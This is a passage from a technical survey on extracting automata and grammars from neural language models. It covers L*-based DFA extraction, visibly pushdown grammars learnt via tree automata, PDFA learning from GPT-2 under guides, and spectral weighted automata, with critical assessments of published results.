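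That test drew random strings of length 22 with ε and δ both set to 0.01, which comes to 530 strings by Angluin's formula. With 64 symbols, a given sequence of three appears in only about one such string in 13,000, so the test would almost certainly miss a rule that forbids it. A recurrent network in the same competition shows that this risk is real. Mayr and colleagues again extracted a two-state machine after 129 queries, with an error rate of only 0.00001 on the hidden test. But Muškardin and colleagues found 18 states in the same network, and stronger testing turned up many more counterexamples even to the 18-state machine.

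They report nothing of the kind for the transformer, so its behaviour may really be that simple. The task was not demanding in any case. In a plot by Eyraud and colleagues, test accuracy on it ranges only from 0.9996 to 1.0 across transformers that use widely different amounts of computation. Either the language was very easy to learn or nearly all the test strings had the same label.

The language model gave a very different result. Each network in this track returns a number between 0 and 1 for a sequence. Muškardin and colleagues sorted these numbers into intervals, using 20 for the transformer, and learnt a Moore machine with the intervals as labels. The transformer's machine has 1,412 states, the most in the track, and they stopped the learning after 200 rounds. Mayr and colleagues submitted a PDFA with 218 states for the same model.

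The mean squared errors were about 0.12 millionths for the Moore machine and 0.18 millionths for the PDFA. An error of 0.12 millionths corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.00035. If most sequences have probabilities far below that, a surrogate that always returned zero would have done almost as well. The machine may be useful as a substitute that takes less compute, but it explains little because nobody can follow 1,412 states by hand.

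### Work since 2024

After the competition, the TAYSIR organisers released the networks and datasets, along with several more transformers trained on the same data (announced on the competition website, *Transformers+RNN*). These would suit a direct comparison of extraction with an imitator, extraction from activations, and pure testing.

Later papers address related problems. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), which cites Adriaensen and Maene, studies automata that write an output string as they read their input. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with small language models trained on three regular languages. On two of the languages, the models predicted only symbols that the target automaton allowed. On the third, accuracy peaked at 98.3 per cent. The experiment also tested whether a linear classifier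 could identify the automaton's current state from the activations of all layers. This test requires knowing the correct automaton in advance, so it can be used to check a proposed surrogate but not to produce one.

Larger automata are harder to learn. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) cites work by Vafa and colleagues on transformers trained on move sequences from board games and routes through city maps. Each domain amounts to a DFA with a huge number of states, which the transformers did not reconstruct. An extraction method that returned the true automaton here would repeat the mistake from the Parity runs on a much larger scale.

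## Controlled experiments: grammars for nested languages

The bracket languages D1, D2 and D4 limit nesting to a fixed depth, so a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) can recognise them. Arithmetic expressions, program code and data formats such as JSON can nest to any depth, so a DFA can be correct on them only up to some depth.

Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked around the limit by using L* to extract a sequence of DFAs from one recurrent network. They looked for the pattern by which each DFA extends the previous one, then converted it into a grammar. They suggest using the grammar to help the network classify strings, because the network becomes less accurate as nesting gets deeper. A grammar that corrects the network's errors is not a faithful copy of the network. The other approach is to learn a grammar directly,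 which is easier for a restricted class of nested languages.

### Visibly pushdown languages

A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack. It can add an item for every opening bracket and remove one for every closing bracket. In a visibly pushdown automaton, each input symbol has a fixed type, which alone determines what happens to the stack. An opening symbol always adds an item, a closing symbol always removes one, and a neutral symbol leaves the stack unchanged. According to *Nested Words*, a web page that collects research on the subject, the idea goes back to a 2004 paper by Alur and Madhusudan.

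These automata recognize the visibly pushdown languages, which include all regular languages and, as *V-Star* (Jia and Tan, 2024) points out, many practical formats such as JSON and XML. For a fixed split of the alphabet, visibly pushdown languages are closed under intersection and complement, while context-free languages in general are closed under neither. These properties are useful for checking a surrogate, because one can intersect its language with a set of forbidden strings and test whether anything is left.

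A visibly pushdown grammar generates such a language with rules of three simple forms. For balanced strings with a as the opening and b as the closing symbol, a language known as Dyck-1, two rules are enough:

```
S → (empty)
S → a S b S
```

The second rule always produces an opening symbol together with its partner, so every string the grammar generates is well-matched.

### From strings to trees

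L* can cope with unlimited nesting if it works with trees that already show which brackets belong together. The encoding goes as follows:

- The empty string becomes a single leaf, □.
- A neutral symbol becomes a node with one child, which encodes the rest of the string.
- An opening symbol becomes a node with two children. The left child encodes whatever stands between the symbol and its partner. The right child is the partner, whose own single child encodes whatever comes after it.

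In the string aabb, the first a belongs to the last b, with ab between them and nothing after them. The tree is therefore:

```
        a
      /   \
     a     b
    / \    |
   □   b   □
       |
       □
```

Reading the labels from top to bottom and left to right gives back a, a, b, b. Written on one line, the tree is a(a(□, b(□)), b(□)).

A tree automaton works from the leaves upwards. It gives every leaf a state, computes the state of each other node from its label and its children's states, and accepts the tree if the root ends in an accepting state. Two states, "whole" and "tail", are enough for Dyck-1. A node is whole if its subtree spells a well-matched string, and a tail if its subtree spells a closing symbol followed by a well-matched string. Every leaf is whole. A b node is a tail if its child is whole. An a node is whole if its left child is whole and its right child is a tail.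 The automaton rejects every other combination. In the tree for aabb, both b nodes are tails, so the inner a is whole and so is the root. The same three rules work at any depth because the tree's shape already encodes the nesting that would otherwise have to be tracked with a stack.

L* carries over to trees with two changes. The rows of the observation table are trees instead of prefixes, and the columns are contexts, which are trees with one gap, instead of suffixes. Each cell records whether putting the tree into the gap gives a string in the language. For example, □ alone spells the empty string, which is in the language, while b(□) spells b, which is not, so the two trees need different states. Checking that the table is closed requires more work because an opening symbol has two children, so the learner has to try it on every pair of trees that stand for states.

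### Grammars from recurrent networks

Barbot, Bollig and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (2021). Their method, VPL*, learns a tree automaton from a recurrent network and converts it into a visibly pushdown grammar. Where an opening symbol has its partner as right child, the conversion produces one rule for each combination of states. For the two-state automaton above, this gives the rule S → a S b S.

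For equivalence queries they combined random sampling with A* search, a standard algorithm that follows the most promising candidates first. The search ran over the network's internal states, so it needs a network that has such states and access to them. They described their results on networks from earlier work as good but preliminary. Asked by a commenter on the conference page about algorithms that learn visibly pushdown automata directly, without trees, they replied that they had no practical comparison yet and that those algorithms might need fewer queries.

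Da Silva and Yovine replaced the search with the sampling test described earlier, applied to random trees. The method then needs only a yes or no from the model for each string, so it works on transformers.

### The blind spot

Most trees over the alphabet do not encode any string in the prescribed way, yet L* asks about them too. VPL* answers "reject" for all of these trees without running the model, a rule that da Silva and Yovine call the gated policy. They divide the trees into three classes to find out where the rule loses information:

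| Class | Example | String it spells | Gated policy | Hybrid policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct encoding | a(a(□, b(□)), b(□)) | aabb | ask the model | ask the model |
| B: wrong shape, well-matched string | a(a(b(□), □), b(□)) | aabb | reject | reject |
| C: ill-matched string | a(a(□, b(□)), □) | aab | reject | ask the model |

Rejecting the second tree does no harm, since the learner can query aabb using the first. But no correct encoding represents aab, because the first a has no matching b. If the model wrongly accepts aab, the gated policy still records "reject", so the learner cannot discover the error.

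One of da Silva and Yovine's test targets, a function that accepts every string over two brackets and a neutral symbol, shows how misleading this can be. The gated policy rejects every ill-matched string without running the function, so L* returns a three-rule grammar, as though the function could match brackets. The statistical test doesn't detect the error, because it compares the hypothesis with the same gated answers.

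Their first remedy is a detector. Whenever the learner queries a tree that yields an ill-matched string, the detector runs the model on that string and records it if the model accepts. L* still receives the answer "reject", so the grammar stays the same, but it comes with a list of strings on which it is wrong. A recorded string proves that the grammar has an error, but an empty list is much weaker evidence that it has none, since the detector tries only strings that come up during learning.

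Da Silva and Yovine take any such string as proof that the model's language is not visibly pushdown. This is correct only if visibly pushdown languages are defined to contain only well-matched strings. The automata that Jia and Tan define can accept a string with an unmatched bracket, because a closing symbol leaves an empty stack unchanged. Under their definition, the language of the function that accepts every string is visibly pushdown, since it is regular.

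The second remedy, the hybrid policy, passes the model's answers on ill-matched strings to L*. The tree automaton can then represent ill-matched strings that the model wrongly accepts, which a grammar of well-matched strings cannot. In the example, the hybrid learner queries the model on aab. If the model accepts it, the automaton needs a rule that takes an a with a whole on both sides to an accepting state. The conversion to a grammar ignores that rule because it handles only opening symbols that have a partner.

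### Results on 18 targets

Fifteen of the 18 targets are languages from the work of Barbot and colleagues. For these, Da Silva and Yovine queried the languages directly rather than networks trained on them. The languages contain only well-matched strings, so the two policies should behave identically, and they did. The learner tried 24,228 ill-matched trees across the 15 targets, and the detector recorded nothing. The tree automata have one to four states.

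The other three targets accept some ill-matched strings. One accepts every string. Another accepts all balanced strings, and any balanced string with one extra closing bracket in front. The last is a transformer that Molinolo De Ferrari trained on Dyck-1 in 2024. It is bidirectional, meaning its attention covers the whole string.

| Target | Policy | States | Grammar rules | Membership queries | Ill-matched trees tried | Accepted |
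|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | gated | 2 | 3 | 1,117 | 684 | 684 |
| Accepts everything | hybrid | 21 | 429 | 45,051 | 33,478 | 33,478 |
| Extra closing bracket | gated | 2 | 2 | 1,209 | 708 | 134 |
| Extra closing bracket | hybrid | 12 | 20 | 13,491 | 8,576 | 1,777 |
| Transformer | gated | 2 | 2 | 136 | 78 | 33 |
| Transformer | hybrid | 53 | 259 | 13,594 | 12,001 | 9,535 |

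With the gated policy, the learner extracted exactly the two-rule grammar for Dyck-1 from the transformer, but the transformer accepted 33 of the 78 ill-matched trees that the learner tried along the way. A reader who saw only the grammar would therefore wrongly conclude that the model had learnt to match brackets. With the hybrid policy, the transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001 ill-matched trees. Of those accepted, 4,464 had too many closing brackets and 5,071 had too many opening ones. These numbers do not give the model's error rate on ill-matched strings, because the learner's path determines which trees it tries and several trees can represent the same string.

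The detector also indicated the kind of error. For the target with the extra closing bracket, every recorded string had too many closing brackets, which is how that target deviates from Dyck-1.

Da Silva and Yovine report that the gated and hybrid grammars agreed on all well-matched input for all 18 targets, in a sample of 2,000 random trees per target. (The set-up lists only 200 for the transformer.) They have no proof that this holds in general. The test is also weaker than it sounds, because only correctly encoded trees count and they do not report how many of the sampled trees qualified. Without that number, the figure of 100 per cent means little. If a sampler built trees over one pair of brackets and made each node an opening bracket, a closing bracket or an empty leaf with equal probability, about 35 per cent of the trees would be correct encodings, but nearly all of those would be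 the single leaf that stands for the empty string. Only about 27 of the 2,000 would encode anything longer, and about 25 of those would encode just one bracket pair. Their sampler may be better than this.

The comparison is also between two grammars, not between a grammar and the model. There is no agreement rate for the transformer on long or deeply nested strings, so its fidelity to the two-rule grammar on such strings is unknown.

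### What the 53 states mean

The hybrid policy produced 21 states for the function that accepts everything, although a learner that queried every tree would describe that function with one state. The growth from 2 to 53 states is therefore not a measure of how irregular the transformer is.

The extra states come from the rule that rejects misshapen trees with well-matched strings. For example, a tree can consist of a chain of n opening symbols, each with an empty left child and the next symbol on its right, with a chain of m closing symbols attached to the end. With two or more opening symbols, this is never a correct encoding. If n equals m, the string is well-matched and the hybrid policy rejects the tree. Otherwise, the policy uses the function's output, which is to accept. An exact automaton would therefore have to check whether two numbers of any size are equal, which no finite tree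 automaton can do. The learner stopped at 21 states because that automaton passed a statistical test, even though it is not exact.

This also undermines da Silva and Yovine's account of when the hybrid learner terminates. They require that some tree automaton accept trees that spell exactly the strings in the target's language. The function that accepts everything meets this condition, but no finite automaton matches the hybrid policy's answers about that function.

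Dropping the rule would not help in general. A model that has learnt Dyck-1 perfectly would then accept these misshapen trees exactly when n equals m, a condition that a finite tree automaton cannot check either. The hybrid policy handles such a model well, since it rejects everything except correct encodings. It causes problems when the model accepts many ill-matched strings, which is the case it was designed for. Some of the transformer's 53 states may therefore come from the policy rather than the model. The list of accepted strings avoids this problem and is easier to read than 259 rules, most of which da Silva and Yovine describe as unreachable or duplicated.

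All of these results come from one small neural network. Da Silva and Yovine also tried a causal transformer from the same source, in which each position receives information only from earlier ones, but they left it out of the main results because it rejected every non-empty string in their sample. They presented the paper as work in progress. The transformer's alphabet has two symbols, and the sampled trees were at most five levels deep, so the test would have missed errors that appear only in deeper nesting.

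The method also requires someone to specify in advance which symbols open and which close. This split is obvious for a single pair of brackets, but some nested languages don't have one. Barbot and colleagues mention palindromes, where the same letter would have to open in the first half of the string and close in the second. *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (Muškardin and Burgstaller, 2025) presents a learner that works from a fixed set of labelled strings and relies on the same assumption. Jia and Tan's V-Star instead infers the split from valid sample inputs and further queries, and it can treat several characters together as one opening or closing symbol. They designed it for programs such as JSON parsers, which apply exact rules, whereas a trained network may match brackets correctly in some strings and not in others.

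## Studies of pretrained language models: probabilistic and weighted automata

A language model's next-token probabilities are almost never identical after two different prefixes. To extract a PDFA, the learner therefore needs a rule for deciding when two prefixes are similar enough to share a state.

### Comparing probabilities within a tolerance

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, changed L* so that each cell of its observation table holds the probability of a string's last symbol given everything before it. Probabilities of whole strings would not work, because those of long strings are all close to zero and would look alike. The table's first columns are the single symbols and the end marker, so each prefix's row starts with its full next-symbol distribution. Two rows count as equal if all their matching entries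 differ by at most a tolerance t.

This kind of equality is not transitive. With a tolerance of 0.05, a probability of 0.50 matches 0.55, and 0.55 matches 0.60, but 0.50 does not match 0.60. In ordinary L*, equality between rows determines the groups. Here the learner must choose whether to group the 0.55 prefix with the 0.50 prefix or the 0.60 prefix. The algorithm of Weiss and colleagues first makes rough clusters, then splits them until all members of a cluster are within the tolerance of each other and each symbol leads from a cluster to only one next cluster.

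Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024) use a small automaton in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* to show that the grouping can affect the size of the result. Its three states continue the string with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the tolerance is 0.15. Grouping 0.5 with 0.6 reduces the automaton to two states, but grouping 0.5 with 0.4 leaves all three, because those two states lead to states in different groups and so cannot merge.

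Weiss and colleagues tested their algorithm only on recurrent networks. They compared its PDFAs with n-gram models, which are little more than tables of counts and predict the next symbol from the last few symbols (at most five here). The percentages below show how often the surrogate and the network disagreed about the most likely next symbol. SPiCe is a sequence prediction competition with data sets that include artificial languages, natural language, software and biological sequences.

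| Training data | PDFA states | PDFA disagreement | n-gram disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three artificial languages that require unlimited memory | 9, 5, 4 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 12.9%, 12.0%, 18.9% |
| SPiCe 0 | 4,988 | 8.4% | 9.6% |
| SPiCe 1, 2, 3 | 152, 962, 675 | 9.3%, 8.0%, 32.7% | 33.7%, 27.8%, 46.0% |
| SPiCe 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 14 | about 5,000 each | 30–65% | 8–44% |

For the three artificial languages in the first row, the algorithm recovered the structure of the correct automaton exactly. No n-gram model can represent these languages, because the next-symbol probabilities depend on a cycle or a parity that runs from the start of the string. In the last row, the algorithm reached its limit of 5,000 prefixes on all six data sets, and the tables of recent symbols matched the networks much better than the automata did.

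On SPiCe 1, the result depended heavily on the tolerance. At 0.1, the learner quickly accepted a single-state automaton that disagreed with the network 37.6 per cent of the time. Weiss and colleagues obtained the 152-state automaton in the table by using a tolerance of 0.05 and no longer filtering out rare prefixes and suffixes. They suggest starting with a large tolerance and lowering it if the learner accepts a hypothesis too soon.

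### Sorting distributions into fixed classes

Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine avoid the grouping problem by sorting distributions into classes before making any comparisons. Their main example is quantisation, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals. Two distributions belong to the same class if, for each symbol and the end marker, their probabilities lie in the same interval. Two prefixes share a state if their distributions are in the same class now and whenever the same continuation is added to both.

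This relation is transitive, and two prefixes that share a state still share one after the same symbol is appended to both. A relation with these properties is called a congruence. It groups prefixes as the Myhill–Nerode theorem does, but with classes of distributions in place of accept and reject, so L* needs few changes. The grouping is also unique.

The drawback is that similar probabilities fall into different classes when they lie on either side of an interval's edge. With ten intervals of width 0.1, the probabilities 0.59 and 0.61 are separated, while 0.50 and 0.59, which are much further apart, share a class. If a network's probabilities fluctuate slightly around 0.60 where the language has only one state, the learner will create several. Weiss and colleagues considered quantisation but decided against it for this reason. Narrower intervals make the surrogate more precise but add more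 edges.

Both rules are also weak with large vocabularies because they compare one symbol at a time. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over 50 tokens after one prefix and over 50 entirely different tokens after another. Every probability is either 0.02 or 0, so the two distributions count as equal under a tolerance of 0.05 or intervals of width 0.1. Carrasco and colleagues list other ways to form classes that would separate these two distributions, such as requiring the same r most likely symbols or the same set of symbols with non-zero probability. Neither criterion takes account of how large the probabilities are.

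For fixed classes, Carrasco and colleagues prove that a model is regular if and only if it is recognisable. They call a model regular if its prefixes fall into finitely many groups, and recognisable if some PDFA gives a distribution in the right class after every prefix. If such a PDFA exists, their version of L* always ends with the smallest one, provided that it gets exact answers to its equivalence queries.

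With a tolerance this is no longer true. Suppose the tolerance is 0.15 and the only symbol is a. A model continues the string with probability 0.4 after 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on symbols, with the gaps growing by one each time, and with probability 0.6 after any other number. A one-state PDFA that always continues with probability 0.5 is never off by more than 0.1, so it is within the tolerance. But a learner that groups prefixes by comparing their futures cannot put a and aaa in the same group. Adding aa to each gives strings of three and five symbols, where the model's probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, and this difference exceeds the tolerance. Because no two gaps are the same, this happens for every pair of prefixes with 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on symbols. The learner would therefore need infinitely many groups, although one state is enough.

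With quantisation into ten intervals, this model also has infinitely many groups, and only a coarse division, such as three intervals, puts 0.4 and 0.6 in the same interval. If the classes are fixed and the queries are exact, a learner that never finishes proves that no PDFA of the requested precision exists, whereas a method that uses a tolerance may fail to find a small automaton that does exist. Neither result shows whether a particular transformer is regular, and for a real language model the equivalence queries are only approximate.

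### Omit-Zero

The same research group applied the approach to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Constrained LLM through PDFA-Learning*, kept the task manageable by restricting what GPT-2 could generate. They used two restrictions:

- A guide is an automaton that specifies in each of its states which symbols may come next. The guide and GPT-2 process the same string in parallel, and every forbidden symbol gets probability zero.
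- A sampling rule then narrows the choice further. Top-2 sampling keeps the two most likely symbols and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one.

Most symbols now have probability zero. GPT-2 would still return a distribution after a forbidden symbol, but the restricted generator can never produce a string that contains one. Carrasco and colleagues therefore redefined a state. Two prefixes that can both occur share a state if their distributions are in the same class after every continuation that is possible for both. Two distributions can be in the same class only if they give non-zero probability to the same symbols.

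Their algorithm, Omit-Zero, uses this definition to save queries. It stores its results in a tree instead of a table. Each leaf is a prefix that represents one state, and each branching point is a suffix that separates the states below it. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It takes a leaf and extends its prefix by each symbol that has a non-zero probability.
2. It finds the successor state by moving the extended prefix down the tree. At each branching point it runs the model on the prefix followed by the suffix there, and takes the branch for the resulting class. If there is no such branch yet, the prefix becomes a new leaf.
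3. It sends every symbol with probability zero to a single undefined state, without querying the model.
4. It tests the hypothesis only on strings that the hypothesis can generate. If the model and the hypothesis differ on one, it cuts the string at the first point of difference and uses that prefix to add a state.

If the target is a PDFA, Omit-Zero always returns the smallest equivalent PDFA. Carrasco and colleagues timed Omit-Zero on random PDFAs with about 250 to 1,000 states and ten symbols. At 1,000 states, it was about 24 times as fast as the original algorithm, which also explores impossible strings, and about three times as fast as a version whose teacher marks such strings as undefined.

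These speedups do not carry over directly to language models. The random PDFAs had many zeros by design, which favours an algorithm that skips them. The targets were also known automata, so equivalence queries could be answered exactly. With GPT-2, the learner has to test strings from random walks through its hypothesis, and each membership query requires at least one run of the network. Omit-Zero's speedup on GPT-2 depends on how many symbols the guide and the sampling rule exclude.

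The sampling rule can also change the language unexpectedly. In one example by Carrasco and colleagues, a small PDFA generates strings that start with *a* in 30 per cent of cases and with *b* in 70 per cent, and every string eventually ends. After *b*, the end marker is the third most likely option, so top-2 sampling removes it and 70 per cent of the strings go on forever.

### Professions after "man" and "woman"

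A guide usually works with words, while GPT-2 works with tokens, and the translation depends on a setting of the tokeniser. If the tokeniser puts a space in front of each word, "medicine" is a single token. Without the space, it becomes three: "med", "ic" and "ine". Carrasco and colleagues define the probability of such a word after a text u as the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(\text{medicine} \mid u) = P(\text{med} \mid u)\; P(\text{ic} \mid u\,\text{med})\; P(\text{ine} \mid u\,\text{med}\,\text{ic})$$

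If the three factors are 0.010, 0.6 and 0.9, the word has a probability of 0.0054. A competing single-token word with probability 0.008 then ranks higher, even though GPT-2 assigns "med" a higher probability as the next token. Each word of the guide can thus require several runs of the network.

For their first case study, they took a test for gender bias from earlier work and turned it into a guide. The guide allows "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in", followed by one of ten fields: medicine, art, computer science, science, information systems, math, engineering, social sciences, humanities or business. They ran Omit-Zero with top-2 sampling and both tokeniser settings. The learnt PDFAs contain these probabilities:

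| Text so far | With a space before each word | Without the space |
|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

The setting changes the conclusion about bias, because engineering appears only after "man" with the space and only after "woman" without it. The version with spaces is probably closer to how GPT-2 behaves on ordinary text, since the other seems to feed it run-together strings such as "inmedicine". The product rule may also favor the short words "art" and "math", because longer words usually consist of more tokens.

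Top-2 sampling rescales each pair of probabilities separately, so the increase from 0.57 to 0.65 within one column does not mean that GPT-2 associates medicine more strongly with women. For example, the original probabilities could have been 0.20 for medicine and 0.15 for engineering after "man", and 0.13 for medicine and 0.07 for business after "woman". Rescaling these would give the numbers in the table, even though medicine is less likely after "woman". Top-2 sampling also removes the third most likely field, however close its probability is to that of the second.

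A list of twenty probabilities, one for each field after each sentence, would contain all this information and also show what top-2 sampling removes, so the automaton is not really needed here.

### Numbers between 0 and 1

In the second case study, the guide restricts GPT-2 to writing decimal numbers between 0 and 1. This is a better test of extraction because the guide allows strings of different lengths. Carrasco and colleagues learnt a PDFA with 100 quantisation intervals and a time limit of 30 seconds, then generated 10,000 numbers from it and 10,000 from the guided GPT-2.

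Carrasco and colleagues compared the two samples with standard statistical tests, in which a small p-value means that the samples differ by more than chance would explain. When the guide allowed only the ten single digits, the p-values were all high: 0.64 for the counts in ten equal bins, 0.49 for the counts in 20 bins, 0.86 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the numbers and 0.99 for the same test on their lengths. They regard this as confirmation that the PDFA is very accurate.

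The PDFA reproduces the overall distribution of numbers well. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and with 10,000 numbers in each sample, a p-value of 0.86 corresponds to a gap of less than one percentage point. With much smaller samples, the same p-value could occur despite a large gap. The test does not compare next-digit probabilities after individual prefixes, so it could miss errors after rare prefixes.

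The harder version of the task used all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, many of which contain several digits. Going from ten symbols to 994 raises the number of prefixes of at most two symbols from 111 to nearly a million. Carrasco and colleagues allowed 300 seconds for learning. The PDFA still matched GPT-2 on ten bins, with a p-value of 0.76, but the p-values for 20 bins and for both Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests were extremely small. Ten bins distinguish only the first decimal digit, while 20 bins also separate second digits below 5 from the rest. The PDFA had evidently learnt GPT-2's distribution over first digits but not over later ones.

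They also compared this PDFA with Outlines, a tool that implements the method of Willard and Louf's *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023). Outlines runs the language model itself rather than extracting an automaton from it, and uses a finite-state machine to look up which tokens are allowed at each step. Its numbers differed strongly from those of the guided GPT-2, with a p-value of 3 × 10⁻³³ on ten bins. Both procedures sample from GPT-2 with some tokens forbidden, so their results should agree if they used the same restrictions and settings. The gap more likely reflects a difference in set-up than an advantage of the PDFA.

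Learning the PDFA and generating 10,000 numbers from it was also faster than using Outlines, taking 308 seconds instead of 400. Generating more numbers from a learnt PDFA takes almost no time.

### What the GPT-2 automata describe

Each of these surrogates models GPT-2 combined with a tokeniser setting, a guide and a sampling rule, and contains no information about what GPT-2 would write without them. For example, if the ten fields had a total probability of only 2 per cent after "The man was trained in", the automaton would still divide 100 per cent of the probability between two of them.

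The guide also supplies part of the automaton's structure. Checking the number automaton would show that it never generates a letter, but that property comes from the guide, which the researchers wrote. Finding out what the PDFA captures about GPT-2 would require comparing it with a baseline, such as the same guide with all allowed digits equally likely, but Carrasco and colleagues do not report one.

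### Weighted automata and the Hankel matrix

A weighted automaton avoids the question of when two prefixes are the same, because it can represent one prefix as a mixture of others. It consists of a row vector α of starting weights, a square matrix for each symbol and a column vector β of final weights. The value of a string is

$$f(w_1 w_2 \cdots w_n) = \alpha\, A_{w_1} A_{w_2} \cdots A_{w_n}\, \beta.$$

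Every PDFA is a special case. With state A first and state B second, the earlier PDFA for strings without 00 becomes

$$\alpha = (1,\ 0),\quad A_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad \beta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the string 01, multiplying α by A₀ gives (0, 0.4), multiplying that by A₁ gives (0.32, 0), and multiplying by β gives 0.064, the same probability as before. In a PDFA all the weight is on one state at a time, whereas a general weighted automaton can spread it over several states, and some weights may be negative.

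The number of states that a weighted automaton needs can be read off the Hankel matrix. This infinite table has a row for every prefix and a column for every suffix, and each cell holds the value of the prefix followed by the suffix. *Learning Weighted Finite Automata over the Max-Plus Semiring and its Termination* (2024) points out that the tables in L*-style algorithms are finite blocks of this matrix. For the example, one block looks like this:

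| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by 0 | Followed by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows are different, but the row of 1 is 0.4 times the row of the empty string, and the last row is zero. Only two rows are linearly independent, so the block has rank 2. A weighted automaton can compute a function if and only if the function's Hankel matrix has finite rank, and that rank is the smallest possible number of states. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) trace this classical theorem to a 1961 paper by Schützenberger. In the example, the smallest possible number of states is two, one for A and one for B.

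With a neural network, small irregularities make nearly all rows independent. Spectral extraction deals with this by approximating the matrix with one of low rank:

1. Choose finite sets of prefixes and suffixes, and fill a block H with the model's probabilities for the combined strings.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of H, which writes it as a sum of simple patterns of rank 1, ordered by size. Keep the r largest patterns and discard the rest. The matrices Uᵣ, Σᵣ and Vᵣ describe the part that remains.
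3. For each symbol σ, fill a second block H_σ in which σ stands between the prefix and the suffix. The automaton's matrix for σ is

$$A_\sigma = \Sigma_r^{-1/2}\, U_r^{\top} H_\sigma V_r\, \Sigma_r^{-1/2}.$$

4. Take α and β from the parts of the decomposition that belong to the empty prefix and the empty suffix.

The method needs no equivalence queries or counterexamples. The chosen rank r controls the automaton's size, much as a tolerance does for a PDFA.

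In the 2019 experiments on recurrent networks, Weiss and colleagues also compared their PDFAs with spectral extraction. The PDFAs matched the network's most likely next symbol more often on eight of the ten SPiCe data sets. On SPiCe 0 the spectral method did better, with 5.3 per cent disagreement at rank 150, compared with 8.4 per cent for a PDFA of 4,988 states. It also did almost perfectly on the three artificial languages. Its best results there came at ranks of 80, 49 and 44, although automata with nine, five and four states are enough. A weighted automaton of that size is hard to interpret because every step multiplies a vector by a matrix. The method also doesn't guarantee that the values are probabilities, so some may be negative or the total may differ from 1.

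### A proposed route from transformers to weighted automata

Agarwal and colleagues propose applying spectral extraction to transformers that generate text. They first convert a single attention layer into a recurrent network, then extract a weighted automaton from that network. The recurrent network reads the positions one at a time and keeps track of the logarithm of the sum of the attention weights so far and the weighted average of the values so far.

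The construction has a gap because the attention weights depend on the query at the last position, so the recurrent network would need the last symbol before it starts reading. With a finite alphabet and no position encodings, as in the paper's definition, one could repair this by running a copy of the network for each possible last symbol. The published formulas also divide by the sum of the weights twice, since the update already produces an average. Neither problem affects the extraction, because the spectral method needs only the model's output for each string. One could skip the recurrent network and fill the Hankel matrix by running the transformer directly.

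The harder question is whether a small rank is enough. Agarwal and colleagues show that the automaton is exact on short strings if the matrix has the chosen rank, and that otherwise the error depends on how much of the matrix the approximation misses. They do not show that the part missed is small for a trained transformer. Their algorithm also uses every prefix and suffix up to a maximum length. With ten symbols and a maximum length of three, there are 1,111 prefixes and 1,111 suffixes, so the matrix has more than 1.2 million cells. Weiss and colleagues used at most 1,000 prefixes and 1,000 suffixes.

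A second algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues would check whether samples from a language model fit a given weighted automaton. They claim that it accepts whenever the distance between the two distributions is below a threshold ε and rejects whenever it is above. But the test they rely on only distinguishes distances below ε/3 from distances above ε, and their proof does not cover the distances in between. They have not yet tried either algorithm on a real transformer.

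### Models larger than GPT-2

Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no PDFA or weighted automaton extracted from the next-token probabilities of a model larger than GPT-2. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) comes close. It examines Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on sequences from hidden Markov models, but it looks inside the models for quantities that spectral and n-gram predictors would compute, rather than building an automaton that replaces the model.

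Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build automata from the logs of language models that act as agents. They reduce each step of a log to a type of action, such as a search or an edit, and ignore the model's token probabilities. Each state is the most recent action, so 42 types of action always give 43 states, including the start state. The automata for their twelve data sets have between 7 and 43 states. Features based on these states helped predict whether a task would fail, with an AUROC of up to 0.94 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

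For tau2-bench, one of the benchmarks, a single automaton built from the logs of four language models could replay all four models' logs with a score of 1.000. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the structure more than the language model does. That may be true, but the automaton contains nearly every transition that any of the four models made, so it would replay each model's logs well even if the models behaved quite differently. A stronger test would be to build an automaton from one model's logs and replay the other three models' logs on it.

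## Theory and cost: long contexts and large vocabularies

Carrasco and colleagues restricted GPT-2 to a few words or digits before extracting a PDFA from it, and the PDFA became less accurate when the guide allowed 994 tokens instead of ten. GPT-2's full vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and its context holds up to 1,024. A larger vocabulary and a longer context both increase the computation L* needs, but in different ways.

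### Counting the queries

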